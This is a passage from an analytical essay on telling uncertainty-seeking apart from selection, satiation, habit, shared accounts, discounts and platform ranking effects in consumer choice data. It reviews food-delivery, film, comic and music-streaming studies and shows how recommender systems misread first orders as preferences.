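Selection could explain why first orders on Deliveroo have poorer outcomes, and it can also make a single restaurant's ratings misleading. If people's tastes for a new restaurant are normally distributed with a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and only those who value it above 4.2 return, 37% of first-time customers come back. First visits then average 4.0 and repeat visits 4.61, though nobody's taste has changed. An analyst could mistake the gap for a loss from exploring, or for a liking that grew with familiarity.

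Comparing the same person's first and second ratings to correct for this can produce the opposite mistake. Suppose that meals also vary from night to night with a standard deviation of 0.6, and that people return if their first meal was better than 4.2. Those who return rate their first meal 4.81 on average, partly because they were lucky, and their second 4.40. This drop of 0.4 points could be mistaken for novelty wearing off. Yet across all customers, repeat visits still have a higher average rating than first visits, 4.40 compared with 4.0.

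An analyst can avoid both mistakes by using return visits that did not depend on how the first meal went, such as those of people whose employer orders from the same restaurant every Friday.

### Satiation and variety seeking

People also leave a favourite because they have just had it. Suppose restaurant A is worth 4.2 to a diner, but a meal there lowers that by 0.5 points, and half of the remaining loss recovers each week. Restaurants B and C are both worth 4.0, and the diner has never tried B but knows C well. A week after eating at A, the diner values it at 3.95 and goes to B or C. After two weeks, A is back to about 4.08 and the diner returns.

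A diner who is tired of restaurant A may order from restaurant B for the first time, which looks like exploration in the log. But satiation with A gives the diner no reason to prefer B to C, an equally attractive restaurant that the diner knows but hasn't visited recently, whereas an uncertainty bonus would favor B. An analyst can therefore test for exploration by comparing untried restaurants like B with familiar ones like C. Comparing B only with A would count satiated diners who try B as explorers.

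Data on how good the meal was can also help distinguish generalisation from satiation. After a good noodle meal, a diner who generalises should be more interested in other noodle bars, while a satiated diner wants something else even if the meal was excellent. Both processes can operate at once, so a diner who does not move towards similar restaurants may still have learned from the meal.

Satiation can also produce the same pattern as growing uncertainty. If restaurants change over time, a diner becomes less sure about restaurant A the longer they stay away, and may go back to check. But their appetite for A also recovers during that time, and they may go back for that reason. A change of chef would help to separate the two explanations, because it makes the diner less sure about A without increasing their appetite for it.

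Variety seekers enjoy the change itself, so they may switch even when they are not tired of their last choice. If they just like alternating, they can keep rotating among a few familiar restaurants, whereas someone who explores to learn should stop once they know which restaurant they like best. If variety seekers enjoy unfamiliar places, their orders are much harder to distinguish from those of someone exploring to learn.

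### Fixed tastes and habits

Fixed differences in taste can look like learning. Customers who merely tolerate a brand soon leave, so the repurchase rate among those who remain rises even though no one's taste has changed. An analyst who assumes that everyone started with the same opinion of the brand would wrongly conclude that customers were discovering how good it was.

In *Disentangling Preferences and Learning in Brand Choice Models*, Shin, Misra and Horsky (2012) tested how much this matters by combining purchase records with survey answers from the same people. The survey measured which brands they preferred, so the model did not estimate their tastes from purchases alone. Adding the survey answers greatly reduced the evidence for learning, and Shin and colleagues conclude that models without them "vastly overstated" how much shoppers learned about packaged goods.

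However, the shoppers may have learned about the brands years earlier. Their stated preferences would then reflect past learning, and the result would show that they had little left to learn. That is plausible for groceries but less so for newly opened restaurants. The review *Learning Models* recommends collecting direct measures of what consumers perceive and expect, which would help in both cases.

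State dependence is a rival explanation even after an analyst accounts for differences in taste. A common model gives each brand a fixed value for each shopper and adds a bonus, γ, to the brand the shopper bought last. If a shopper likes two brands equally and γ is 1, they repeat their last choice 73% of the time under a softmax rule with a temperature of 1. They switch less often than they would based on taste alone, even though they have learned nothing about either brand.

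In *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010) found that shoppers tended to repeat purchases even after flexible adjustments for differences in their tastes. Temporary changes in taste that last for several purchases did not explain the pattern either. The data fitted loyalty, in which buying or using a brand changes the shopper's preferences, but not learning or search, in which finding out about alternatives takes effort.

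The effects of loyalty and learning should change differently with experience. If learning is the cause, the fiftieth purchase of a detergent should hardly affect the next choice. In the simple loyalty model, the last purchase adds the same γ however experienced the shopper is. Researchers need long purchase histories that include people's first purchases in the category to use this difference.

Most purchase histories begin after households have already started buying the product. In *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019) examined two common shortcuts for dealing with this. One treats the first brand on record as unrelated to a household's tastes. But households that prefer a brand were probably buying it before the data begin, so this shortcut attributes some of their taste to habit and makes the estimate of habit, γ,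 too large. The other assumes that households start with no habit, which makes γ too small.

The error can be a factor of 2 to 2.5, and it persists in fairly long histories. Simonov and colleagues studied margarine purchases in two panels, covering two and a half years and six years, and concluded that the 2010 study had underestimated loyalty by more than half. The two shortcuts give rough upper and lower limits, so researchers can use them to test quickly whether any state dependence exists. The proposed correction assumes that purchasing had settled into a stable pattern before the data begin, which is reasonable for margarine but not for customers who have just started using a delivery app.

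### Shared orders and discounts

An account may also represent several people. In a small pilot, *Using Mobile Ecological Momentary Assessment to Understand Consumption and Context*, 58 participants reported on 124 food-delivery orders. Of these orders, 54.8% were only for the participant, 15.3% were for family and 13.7% were for a romantic partner.

If one flatmate always orders noodles and the other always orders pizza, and each is equally likely to place the next order, their shared account switches cuisine half the time, which looks like variety seeking although neither person ever switches. When a third flatmate moves in, orders from several new restaurants may appear within a fortnight. This looks like a burst of exploration, even if they are all the newcomer's old favourites. Analysts could check whether a pattern also appears in single-portion orders from people who live alone, though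 such people may explore differently from families.

A discount can lead customers to try a new restaurant even if they don't care about learning what it's like. A diner who expects 4.2 points from restaurant A and 4.0 from restaurant B would switch to B for any discount worth more than 0.2 points. If new restaurants offer more discounts than established ones, customers who choose them for the price will seem to like uncertainty. To separate the two motives, an analyst needs the price each customer would have paid at every available restaurant, including any offers. A drop in repeat orders when the discount ends would suggest that price was the attraction, but repeat orders would also drop if customers tried the restaurant and disliked it.

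### What the app shows

Discounts may also change how high a restaurant is listed. Deliveroo's *Ranking and referencing our partners* (2023) lists current promotions among its main ranking criteria. Customers can therefore choose a discounted restaurant because they saw it first, without ever noticing the discount.

A platform's own exploration creates a more serious problem. In *Food Discovery with Uber Eats*, Uber (2018) explains that its app originally ranked restaurants by how likely the customer was to order from them. Restaurants that had just joined, even well-known ones, received fewer orders than the company expected. The model relied heavily on past data, which these restaurants did not have. Uber therefore added an upper confidence bound score that moved new and rarely shown restaurants up the list. A textbook version of such a score is

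score = r + c × √(ln t / n)

where r is the share of a restaurant's impressions (the times the app has shown it) that led to a click, n is its number of impressions, t is the total for all restaurants, and c sets the size of the boost. Consider two restaurants with a click rate of 5%, one with 100 impressions and the other with 10,000. With c = 0.1, the new restaurant scores about 0.080 and the established one 0.053, so the new one goes first.

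Now suppose the app's customers have no uncertainty bonus and expect to enjoy the two restaurants equally. They always look at the first restaurant on the list but look at the second only half the time. Those who see both choose between them at random. The new restaurant, which is listed first, then gets 75% of the orders.

An analyst who sees only the orders would need an uncertainty bonus to explain this. If the customers' uncertainty is 0.6 for the new restaurant and 0.1 for the established one, a softmax model with a temperature of 0.2 gives β = 0.44. But if the app lists the established restaurant first, the same customers give the new one 25% of their orders and the estimate becomes β = −0.44. They would then appear to avoid uncertainty instead of seeking it, although only the app's ranking has changed.

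The false bonus would even fade as the theory predicts. Uber says a restaurant's score falls smoothly as its impressions accumulate, until other criteria such as relevance take over. Restaurants with many impressions usually also have many ratings, so an analyst who uses the number of ratings as a proxy for customers' uncertainty is using something very close to the quantity that determined the boost.

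Other parts of the Uber Eats system could produce patterns that look like generalisation and responses to bad meals. Someone who often orders spicy Szechuan food will see more restaurants like that, and perhaps some Thai and Japanese ones. They could seem to generalise from one restaurant to similar ones simply because they order whatever appears near the top. The system also uses ratings and delivery delays to predict whether a customer will order from Uber Eats again after trying a particular restaurant. A restaurant could therefore drop down the list after a bad order, and the customer would appear to have abandoned it.

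Uber also adjusted its ranking to include more varied cuisines, so that people would not see only what they usually order. Without this change, a customer who had ordered nothing but ramen would see mostly ramen restaurants, though they might not want ramen every time. With it, the same customer might try a taco restaurant because they were bored with ramen, because they were curious about tacos, or because the app had moved it up the list.

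A platform's own randomization can also look like random exploration by its customers. *Bandits for Recommender Systems* (Yan, 2022) describes how DoorDash used Thompson sampling to decide which cuisine filters to show. For each cuisine, it drew a random number from a distribution based on how many of the customer's orders were of that cuisine and how many were not. Ignoring the regional data that DoorDash used for new customers, the distribution for noodles would have a standard deviation of 0.20 for someone with two noodle orders out of five, and 0.07 for someone with twenty out of fifty. A customer's filters would therefore vary less as they ordered more. If customers tend to choose from the filters they see, their orders would also become less variable, as they would if the customers had started out exploring at random and gradually stopped.

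### Deliveroo's ranking over time

These mechanisms could matter for the Deliveroo study, but the company's later practices are poor evidence of what customers saw in February and March 2018. In *You got served*, Brooks-Bartlett (2019), a Deliveroo data scientist, explains that the company formed a team to improve its restaurant ranking in October 2018, more than six months after those orders. The team first ranked restaurants by averaging their popularity and estimated delivery time, then moved to machine-learning models that predicted whether a customer would order from each restaurant.

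Brooks-Bartlett warns that ranking restaurants by popularity can create a feedback loop, in which a popular restaurant moves to the top, gets more orders because of its position, and so looks even more popular. Such a ranking would favour restaurants with many ratings and make customers seem to avoid uncertainty. If Deliveroo was already ranking by popularity in early 2018, this would have biased the data against the finding that customers were drawn to uncertain restaurants. Special promotion of new restaurants would have biased the data towards that finding.

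By 2023, Deliveroo was personalising its ranking and could show customers a "New on Deliveroo" carousel, a row of recently added restaurants. Deliveroo's *Ranking policy* (2026) includes the same carousel and another called "Order again". The two could distort order data in opposite directions. A row of new restaurants encourages orders that look like uncertainty seeking. "Order again" has no restaurants to show a first-time customer and more to show as they try more places, so it could make exploration decline with experience even if the customer's curiosity didn't change.

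To separate customers' preferences from the effects of the app's ranking, researchers need a record of what each customer saw and in what order, including on visits when they ordered nothing. Platforms may have much of this data. Deliveroo, for example, trained its ranking models on sessions that listed the available restaurants and marked the one the customer ordered from. But adjusting for position is not enough, because the app ranks restaurants partly by predictions of what the customer will like. Comparing restaurants with nearly identical ranking scores would reduce this problem, and randomising what customers see would largely remove it.

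Restricting the data to restaurants that customers searched for by name would remove some of the app's influence, but it would also remove many of the restaurants they had never heard of.

### Measures that disagree

Even with perfect exposure data, researchers would still have to decide what counts as a tendency to explore. Anvari, Billinger and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures*, gave 678 people four self-report measures and five decision tasks, which produced seven measures of exploration. If these seven measures all reflected one general tendency, people who explored a lot in one task should have explored a lot in the others.

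Only two correlations between measures of exploration from different tasks were statistically significant, at 0.17 and 0.23, so even the more closely related pair shared only about 5% of its variance. For most other pairs, the researchers could conclude that the correlation was below 0.2. These included a pair from two very similar tasks, one in which people sample options freely before making a final choice and another in which they can give up a chance to earn points to see an outcome. A statistical model with a general tendency to explore did not explain the results convincingly, and the best model treated behaviour as specific to each task.

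The behavioural measures were moderately stable. When 254 of the participants repeated the study a month later, their scores on each measure correlated with their earlier ones at between 0.44 and 0.69. Moderate stability limits how strongly two measures can correlate. For the two similar tasks, a true correlation of 0.4 between people's lasting tendencies would produce a measured correlation of only about 0.2. The results are therefore strong evidence against treating the tasks as interchangeable, but weaker evidence against any general tendency.

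Anvari and colleagues suggest that people may explore in some areas of life but not others, or that abstract tasks may miss a general tendency that appears in everyday life. They also cite the earlier experiment in which people searched for rewards among options arranged by position or by abstract features. The two versions had the same reward structure, but people's directed exploration was only weakly correlated across them (a rank correlation of 0.18). The correlation for random exploration was 0.43.

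Supermarket shoppers seem more consistent than people doing laboratory tasks, since those who often switched brands of one product tended to switch brands of others. But a shopper's purchases have many circumstances in common, unlike a set of separate laboratory tasks. Someone buying for a family of five, or living near a large shop with frequent discounts, may switch brands of coffee, yoghurt and detergent without being especially curious about any of them. Anvari and colleagues make a similar point about city dwellers, who have more opportunities to explore in many parts of life. To show that shoppers have "exploration personalities", researchers would need to find the same consistency among people with similar households, shops and prices.

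## Experiments that change what people know or are shown

In an ordinary purchase history, a restaurant that a customer knows little about usually differs from a familiar one in other ways too. It may be newer, less popular or lower on the app's list, and an analyst can't easily tell which difference affected the order. An outside change can help isolate the effect of knowledge if it alters what customers know while the food and their tastes stay the same.

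Suppose a diner expects 4.2 points of enjoyment from restaurant A and 4.0 from the untried restaurant B, as in the earlier examples, and an app reduces the diner's uncertainty about B from 0.6 to 0.3 without changing the expected value. Under softmax with a temperature of 0.2, the probability of choosing B would fall from 56% to 38% for a diner with β = 0.5 and rise from 10% to 18% for a diner with β = −0.5. Researchers can therefore infer the sign of β from whether diners become more or less likely to choose B.

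Real interventions rarely change uncertainty alone. Most information about a restaurant changes how good people expect it to be as well as how uncertain they are. A supermarket coupon lowers the price of trying a product, and a platform's test of boosting new content changes what users see.

What people are shown also affects what they can learn about their own tastes. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) presents a model in which a provider chooses which goods or bundles to offer, and a consumer works out her preferences from how much she enjoyed them. If an app always sold the same noodles and dumplings together, for example, neither the customer nor an analyst could tell which of the two she liked, but an experimenter could offer them separately.

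### Restaurant ratings that rose overnight

Aziz, Li and Telang, in *The Consequences of Rating Inflation on Platforms*, changed the ratings that customers saw on a food-delivery platform in a large Asian city. The platform's ratings had once been high and close together. In one neighbourhood, 35 of the 48 restaurants were rated between 4.1 and 4.3. The platform had therefore lowered the ratings and spread them out so that customers could tell restaurants apart more easily.

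About 16 months after that correction, in April 2017, the researchers and the platform reversed it in one neighbourhood. The average rating of the 48 restaurants there rose from 3.45 to 4.16 stars, while the standard deviation fell from about 0.24 to 0.16. The number of distinct ratings fell from 12 to 8, so more restaurants had identical scores. The restaurants had no reason to change, and average spending per order stayed about the same.

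The neighbourhood had 3,753 customers in the weeks before the change. The researchers picked it because it was relatively isolated, so few people would see both kinds of rating, and they dropped the 280 users who had ordered from both areas. The rest of the city kept the corrected ratings and served as the control group. The researchers used a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change in the control group from the change in the treated group. If trial fell by 10% in the neighbourhood and 3% elsewhere, for instance, they would attribute roughly 7% to the new ratings. This works if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, as they roughly had in the five weeks before the change.

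Less informative ratings have two opposing effects on whether customers try a restaurant they haven't ordered from before. They make ordering riskier, because customers are less sure whether the restaurant is good, but also more valuable, because customers who can't rely on ratings learn more from the order. The experiment directly tests which effect is larger, and Aziz and colleagues expected it to be the risk.

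Customers in the treated neighbourhood tried about 7% fewer new restaurants per week, counting only weeks in which they ordered something. A second analysis compared them with a weighted combination of similar customers elsewhere and estimated the fall at 25%, with a confidence interval from 6% to 40%. Orders rose by about 3.5%, though this estimate was only marginally significant. Sales shifted towards restaurants that were already popular.

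Averaging trials over only the weeks when a customer ordered could exaggerate the fall. Customers ordered in roughly a third of weeks and placed about two orders in each. If all the extra orders came from familiar restaurants in weeks when customers would otherwise not have ordered, they would lower this average by nearly 7%, even if nobody tried fewer restaurants. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because sales rose by 9.9 orders per restaurant per week overall but by 11.8 among repeat customers, which suggests that orders from new customers fell. However, the two estimates come from slightly different samples, and the gap between them is not much larger than their statistical error.

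Even if trial did fall, β might not be negative, because less informative ratings also lower the expected value of the best-looking untried restaurant. Suppose restaurants' true quality averages 4.0, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and a diner considers the highest-rated of ten untried places. That restaurant is worth 4.46 on average if ratings reveal quality perfectly, but 4.32 if the correlation between ratings and quality is 0.7. A diner who neither likes nor dislikes uncertainty, and whose favourite is worth 4.4, would try the new place in the first case but stay with the favourite in the second.

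The rise in the average rating probably worked in the opposite direction. Customers judge a favourite mainly from experience, so an extra 0.7 stars should improve their opinion of untried restaurants more than their opinion of favourites. That makes the fall in trial more striking, unless customers noticed that every rating had jumped and stopped trusting the ratings. The study therefore identifies the combined effect of higher and more tightly bunched ratings on trial, not the uncertainty bonus. It also covers only one neighbourhood and four weeks after the change, so customers may since have learned what the new scores meant.

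Ratings also reduce only some kinds of uncertainty. In a large online experiment by Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2025), ratings helped people find better products when everyone agreed on which products were good, but not when tastes differed. Customers who are mainly unsure whether a restaurant will suit their taste may hardly react to a change in its rating.

A delivery app could better isolate the effect of uncertainty by showing each customer the average of a random sample of a restaurant's ratings and stating whether the sample contained 10 ratings or 100. For restaurants whose displayed average is close to the city's average, sample size should affect customers' uncertainty but hardly change their expectations. The app could also include restaurants that are about to close, which are just as risky to try but offer little benefit from learning whether they're good, since the customer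 can't go back.

### Showing a film and recommending it

Recommendations can change both what people see and what they believe. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, separated these effects on MovieLens, a non-commercial website that recommends films but doesn't stream them. For each user, the researchers took the 750 unwatched films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them into groups of three with similar predictions. They randomly assigned one film in each group to each of three arms:

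- Control films appeared neither in the experiment's surveys nor among the recommendations.
- Exposure-only films could appear in a survey that showed the title and poster and asked what rating the user expected to give the film and how certain they were.
- Recommendation films could appear in the same survey and also among the eight "top picks" on the homepage.

The main analysis covers 1,006 users over about six months in 2021. Because each user had films in all three arms, differences between users can't explain the results. The table shows the percentage of films that users watched, among groups in which at least one film had appeared in a survey or as a recommendation. The stricter measure requires evidence that the user watched the film during the experiment.

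| Arm | Any new rating counts as watching | Stricter measure |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Exposure only | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Recommendation | 3.6% | 3.2% |

Exposure alone had a much smaller effect on the stricter measure. The survey asked users whether they had already seen each film, so it probably prompted some to rate films they had watched years earlier. Recommendation added between 1.3 and 1.8 percentage points to the effect of exposure, depending on the measure.

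Users were also more likely to watch films they felt sure about. The chance of watching a film rose by about one percentage point with each extra star of expected rating, and fell by two to three points from the lowest to the highest level of uncertainty. This looks like a negative β, and it is based on people's own reports of their uncertainty, which the delivery studies lacked. However, the researchers did not randomise uncertainty, so planning to watch a film may make people more certain about it, for example by leading them to read about it.

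Film choices are also unlikely to show an uncertainty bonus, because people watch most films only once. The diner choosing between A and B needed two later orders to make trying B worthwhile, but a viewer who discovers a good film can usually use that knowledge only to choose similar ones. Restaurant customers might therefore not avoid uncertainty even if film viewers do.

Recommendations had little effect on beliefs. On average, they had no detectable effect on users' uncertainty or on the gap between users' expected ratings and the website's predictions. They did have an effect when users were very unsure to begin with. At the highest level of uncertainty, a recommendation lowered uncertainty by about 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1 and moved the expected rating about 0.055 stars closer to the website's prediction. Given how beliefs were related to watching, these changes together would raise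 the chance of watching a film by only about 0.1 percentage points.

Aridor and colleagues could measure a user's beliefs about a film again only if the user had not yet watched it, so they missed people whom the recommendation had already persuaded to watch it. But recommended films appeared as top picks on the homepage, where users were looking for something to watch and could click through to a trailer, whereas the survey did not let users open a film's page. Recommendation raised the chance of visiting that page by 4.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 1.2%. Some of the effect that the researchers attribute to information may therefore come from showing the film when users were choosing what to watch.

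*The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the study, states in its abstract that information matters more than exposure, particularly for less experienced consumers. Nearly all recommender systems combine the two. *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search* reports another randomised field experiment, which tries to separate them from each other and from the benefit of making a website easier to navigate.

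The surveys also help check assumptions behind the studies of order histories. Users were less uncertain about films with more public ratings, which supports using the number of ratings as a rough proxy for uncertainty. They also had more similar expectations about similar films, and were less uncertain about a film if they had watched others like it. Both patterns are consistent with users generalising from one film to similar ones. Having similar films recommended was not associated with lower uncertainty, so users seem to have learned more from watching a film than from seeing one recommended.

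Platforms don't normally collect users' reports of how much they expect to like a film and how certain they are. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) makes more than a year of these reports public. Researchers could use them to compare films that a user expected to like equally but with different levels of certainty, though they would still need to randomly vary users' uncertainty to establish cause and effect.

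### The same comics in a different order

The experiments so far leave open whether people's enjoyment stays the same while they explore. Bandit algorithms, such as the upper confidence bound rule and Thompson sampling, repeatedly choose among options and learn from the results. The standard versions assume each option has a fixed average reward. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption with comics, which people can read quickly and often have no strong opinions about.

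Paid online participants read 50 comics, ten from each of five series, and rated how much they enjoyed each comic from 1 to 9. One group of 40 switched series after every comic, while another group of 38 read all ten comics from one series before moving to the next. Both groups read the same comics, in the same order within each series. If enjoyment were fixed, the two groups should have given each series about the same average rating.

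The mixed order raised the average rating by 0.57 points for a liberal political series, 0.45 for a conservative one and 0.29 for a family series. The differences for the other two series were not statistically significant. Overall, ratings were about 0.3 points higher in the mixed order. Satiation explains this more naturally than general tiredness does, because both groups read 50 comics. Tiredness could still explain why the results differed between series, if participants gave lower ratings to whatever came last.

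People who read comics every day showed the opposite pattern. They rated all five series 0.39 to 0.69 points higher when they read each one in a block, while less frequent readers gave ratings 0.55 to 1.47 points higher in the mixed order. Liu and colleagues suggest that infrequent readers may want variety because they are exploring their interests, or that the two groups become satiated at different rates. Each subgroup contained only 16 to 23 people per order. The confidence intervals come from resampling individual ratings rather than people, so they are probably too narrow.

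The comparison identifies an effect of exposure, but it can't identify an uncertainty bonus because neither group chose what to read. It avoids a problem in the Deezer study of repeated listening, which included only people who had kept encountering the songs. Here the experimenters decided how many comics everyone read, so people who disliked a series could not drop out of its average.

Another 74 participants chose the next series themselves, and their choices could support a better test. Their earlier ratings indicate how much they liked each series, the number of comics read roughly indicates how well they knew it, and the choice buttons appeared in random order. An analyst could check whether participants choosing between series they had rated equally favoured those they knew less well. Satiation would still be a problem, because people would also be less tired of a series they had read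 less. The two fixed orders would help estimate the size of that effect.

### Songs in random order

Platforms can also use randomisation to remove the influence of their own rankings. *The Music Streaming Sessions Dataset* (Brost, Mehrotra and Jehan, 2019) contains records of 160 million Spotify listening sessions, with about 3.7 million tracks. Spotify's usual shuffle favours some tracks over others, but a labelled subset of the sessions used a shuffle that gave every track an equal chance. The dataset includes a copy of the playlist for each of these sessions, so an analyst knows which tracks could have come next and how likely each one was.

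An analyst can use these probabilities to estimate how another way of ordering songs would have performed, without trying it on listeners. Suppose a playlist has 50 tracks and a proposed system would play a certain song next 10% of the time. Random shuffling plays it 2% of the time, so the analyst gives each play of that song a weight of 10/2 = 5. The analyst then averages the weighted outcomes across all plays to estimate how often listeners would skip songs under the proposed system.

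The method becomes unreliable for long sequences because the weights multiply. If each of ten songs has a weight of 5, the whole sequence has a weight of 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million. A few sessions that happen to match the proposed system would then determine almost the entire result.

Random shuffling also means that a song's position can't reflect the platform's prediction of whether the listener will like it. This avoids part of the problem with food-delivery rankings, but listeners still chose the playlist. The public records identify sessions rather than people, so an analyst can't tell whether someone has heard a song before or how uncertain they are about it. The release also excludes sessions with tracks below a minimum level of popularity, which probably removes many of the songs that listeners knew least about.

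The sessions therefore identify the effect of playing one song instead of another, not an uncertainty bonus. Letting a song play is also weaker evidence of preference than choosing it. Brost and colleagues found that, across the dataset, listeners were least likely to skip a song when it started because the previous one finished. They were more likely to skip songs they had selected themselves, perhaps because people who let music run in the background pay less attention to individual tracks.

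Spotify could test for an uncertainty bonus by linking data from random shuffles to listeners' full histories. If two songs are new to a listener who seems equally likely to enjoy either, a positive bonus should lead the listener to wait longer before skipping the one whose appeal is harder to predict. Because the order is random, the platform could not have placed that song at a moment when the listener was unlikely to skip anything.

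## What goes wrong when a first purchase or play is counted as a preference

Platforms usually treat a first order or first play as evidence of liking, although researchers haven't settled whether people seek uncertainty or avoid it. *Online Convex Optimization Perspective for Learning from Dynamically Revealed Preferences* (2020), for example, states that clicks and film streams "reflect the user's true preferences". In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) describe a similar assumption as central to research on preference learning, and argue that it can fail when people are still learning what they want. In their example, a robot helps someone who is trying several desk arrangements to see what works. If the robot assumes the person already knows what they like, it will draw the wrong conclusion.

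### The size of the error

The diner from the earlier examples expects 4.2 points of enjoyment from the familiar restaurant A and 4.0 from the untried restaurant B, with uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.6. With β = 0.5, A scores 4.25 and B scores 4.30. Suppose the diner chooses between these scores by the softmax rule with a temperature of 0.1, or an inverse temperature of 10. The probability of choosing B is then

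P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (4.30 − 4.25))) ≈ 0.62

A value learner that assumes softmax choice on value alone would work backwards from this figure. It would take the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.5, divide by 10, and infer that B is better than A by 0.05 points. In fact the diner expects B to be worse by 0.20. The general formula is

inferred V(B) − V(A) = true V(B) − V(A) + β × (σ(B) − σ(A))

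The last term is the error, here 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.25. It reverses the ranking whenever it exceeds A's true lead.

A negative bonus produces the opposite error. With β = −0.5, A scores 4.15 and B scores 3.70, so the diner chooses B only about 1% of the time and the learner infers that B is worse by 0.45. Even if the diner expected 4.4 points from B, they would still choose A 62% of the time, and the learner would wrongly rank A first. An app that then stopped showing B would also keep the diner from finding out how good it is.

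### More orders and more experience

Collecting more first orders doesn't correct the error, because the bonus pushes every customer in the same direction and so doesn't average out. With 100 first-time customers like this diner, the learner's estimate of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.02. With 10,000, the standard error falls to about 0.002, but the estimate is still wrong.

Orders from more experienced customers are better evidence of preference, because the bonus shrinks as customers learn. The table is calculated with β set to 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6 for meals at B. It is also based on the assumption that these meals match the diner's expectations on average, so only the diner's uncertainty about B changes.

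| Earlier meals at B | Uncertainty about B | Chance of choosing B | Inferred value of B minus A | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 62% | +0.05 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 41% | −0.04 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 27% | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 18% | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| 35 | 0.10 | 12% | −0.20 | 0.00 |

One meal is enough to correct the ranking in this example, though the learner still greatly underestimates A's lead. But a newly opened restaurant has mostly first-time customers, so the error tends to be largest for the items the platform knows least about.

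*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) studies how an observer can infer someone's beliefs from their choices alone. Experienced customers also make this inference harder, because once they have settled on a favourite, very different beliefs about the alternatives produce nearly the same behaviour. A diner with no remaining uncertainty would order from B about three times in 10,000 if they thought it was 0.8 points worse than A, and about six times in a million if they thought it was 1.2 points worse. In either case, a log of a few hundred orders would probably contain none from B.

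Petriconi and colleagues also point out that, without additional information, the choices of someone who is still learning reveal only their current beliefs. Even an observer who knew β exactly would recover the 4.0 points the diner expects from B, not B's actual value to the diner.

An observer can learn more from the whole history of someone's exploration, since the point at which a person gives up on an option is a clue to how bad it is. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) shows that an observer who knows the person's exploration rule can use such clues to recover true values. Counting how often each option is chosen is not enough. Under a standard upper confidence bound rule, a person who makes T choices picks an inferior option roughly c × ln(T)/Δ² times, where Δ is how much worse it is. Because c varies between options, an observer who assumes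 that c is 1 when it is really 2 will estimate Δ about 29% too low, however long the record.

Curiosity may also decline less steadily than the table assumes. Li and Tuzhilin (2026), in *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?*, argue that people become curious when they notice a gap in their knowledge, so they must already know something about the subject. A viewer who has seen many heist films might therefore be more curious about another heist film than about one in an unfamiliar genre, although an uncertainty bonus would favour the unfamiliar genre. They built a recommender system based on this idea and tested it in an experiment on a large Asian video platform, where it increased clicks, views and time spent, with larger gains among users with longer viewing histories. If those users were more curious, experience may not remove the error for new items that resemble familiar ones.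 However, the larger gains could also arise because longer histories give the system more data. People might also click on more videos out of curiosity without liking them more.

### Random exploration and noise

Suppose the diner has no uncertainty bonus but chooses more variably, with a temperature of 0.4. They would order from B 38% of the time. A learner that assumes a temperature of 0.1 would infer that B is worse by 0.05 instead of 0.20. It would underestimate the difference but still rank the restaurants correctly. Slips and inattention have a similar effect, as long as they don't favor one restaurant.

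In Thompson sampling, by contrast, choices become more variable as uncertainty grows. *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth* uses this distinction to compare models of exploration. If A and B were the only options, the diner would pick B about 37% of the time. More uncertainty about B would raise this toward 50% but never above it, so the learner would still rank A first.

With more restaurants, even this kind of random exploration can lead the diner to choose the uncertain one most often. Suppose that, besides B, the diner has three familiar restaurants, each with an expected value of 4.2 and an uncertainty of 0.1. The values the diner draws for B vary much more, so B has the highest draw about 32% of the time and each of the others about 23%. A learner would rank B first, although the diner expects it to be the worst of the four and gives it no bonus.

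Random exploration may be particularly relevant to music. In *Learning by consuming in the lab* (Lévy-Garboua, Owen and colleagues, 2026), participants repeatedly chose between musical styles and reported their satisfaction after each choice. The best-fitting model included random exploration that decreased over time. Early exploration was more intensive with unfamiliar styles, but some continued throughout the experiment even with familiar ones. A streaming service therefore can't assume that an experienced listener has stopped exploring.

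### One hundred first orders

Suppose 100 diners try B and we count each first order as a success, for a total of 100. As in the earlier example of who returns to a new restaurant, about 37 of them will find B better than A and come back. The other 63 will value B at 3.64 on average, more than half a point below A.

Counting first orders can put the wrong restaurant at the top. If only 60 people try another new restaurant, C, but 42 of them become regulars, the count ranks B above C even though C has more regulars. Ranking by total orders would eventually put C ahead as its regulars kept returning, but a platform often has to rank new restaurants before then.

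In *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2021) analyse a recommender system that is told only whether a user accepts each suggestion. The user keeps a range of plausible values for each option and rejects a suggestion only if another option's range lies entirely above it. For example, a diner who thinks A is worth between 4.1 and 4.3 and B between 3.4 and 4.6 would accept B, because the ranges overlap. The acceptance shows only that the diner doesn't consider B clearly worse than anything else. A rejection is more informative, because it means the user considers another option clearly better.

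The system can still find the user's best option, but it needs many more interactions than it would with data on how much the user enjoyed each one. If δ is the chance of picking the wrong option, the number of interactions grows in proportion to 1/δ, instead of ln(1/δ) with enjoyment data. Reducing δ from 10% to 0.1% therefore takes about 100 times as many interactions, compared with about three times as many with enjoyment data.

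### From one trial to the next

A platform can make the error worse by acting on it. Suppose B is a noodle bar and the diner has a bad meal there, worth 3.0 points. The app records the order as a success and puts a similar noodle bar at the top of the list. Under the earlier assumptions about learning from similar restaurants, the diner now expects 3.60 points from the second noodle bar, with an uncertainty of 0.49. With β = 0.5, the second noodle bar scores 3.85 and A scores 4.25, so a diner who looked at both would choose the noodle bar about 2% of the time.

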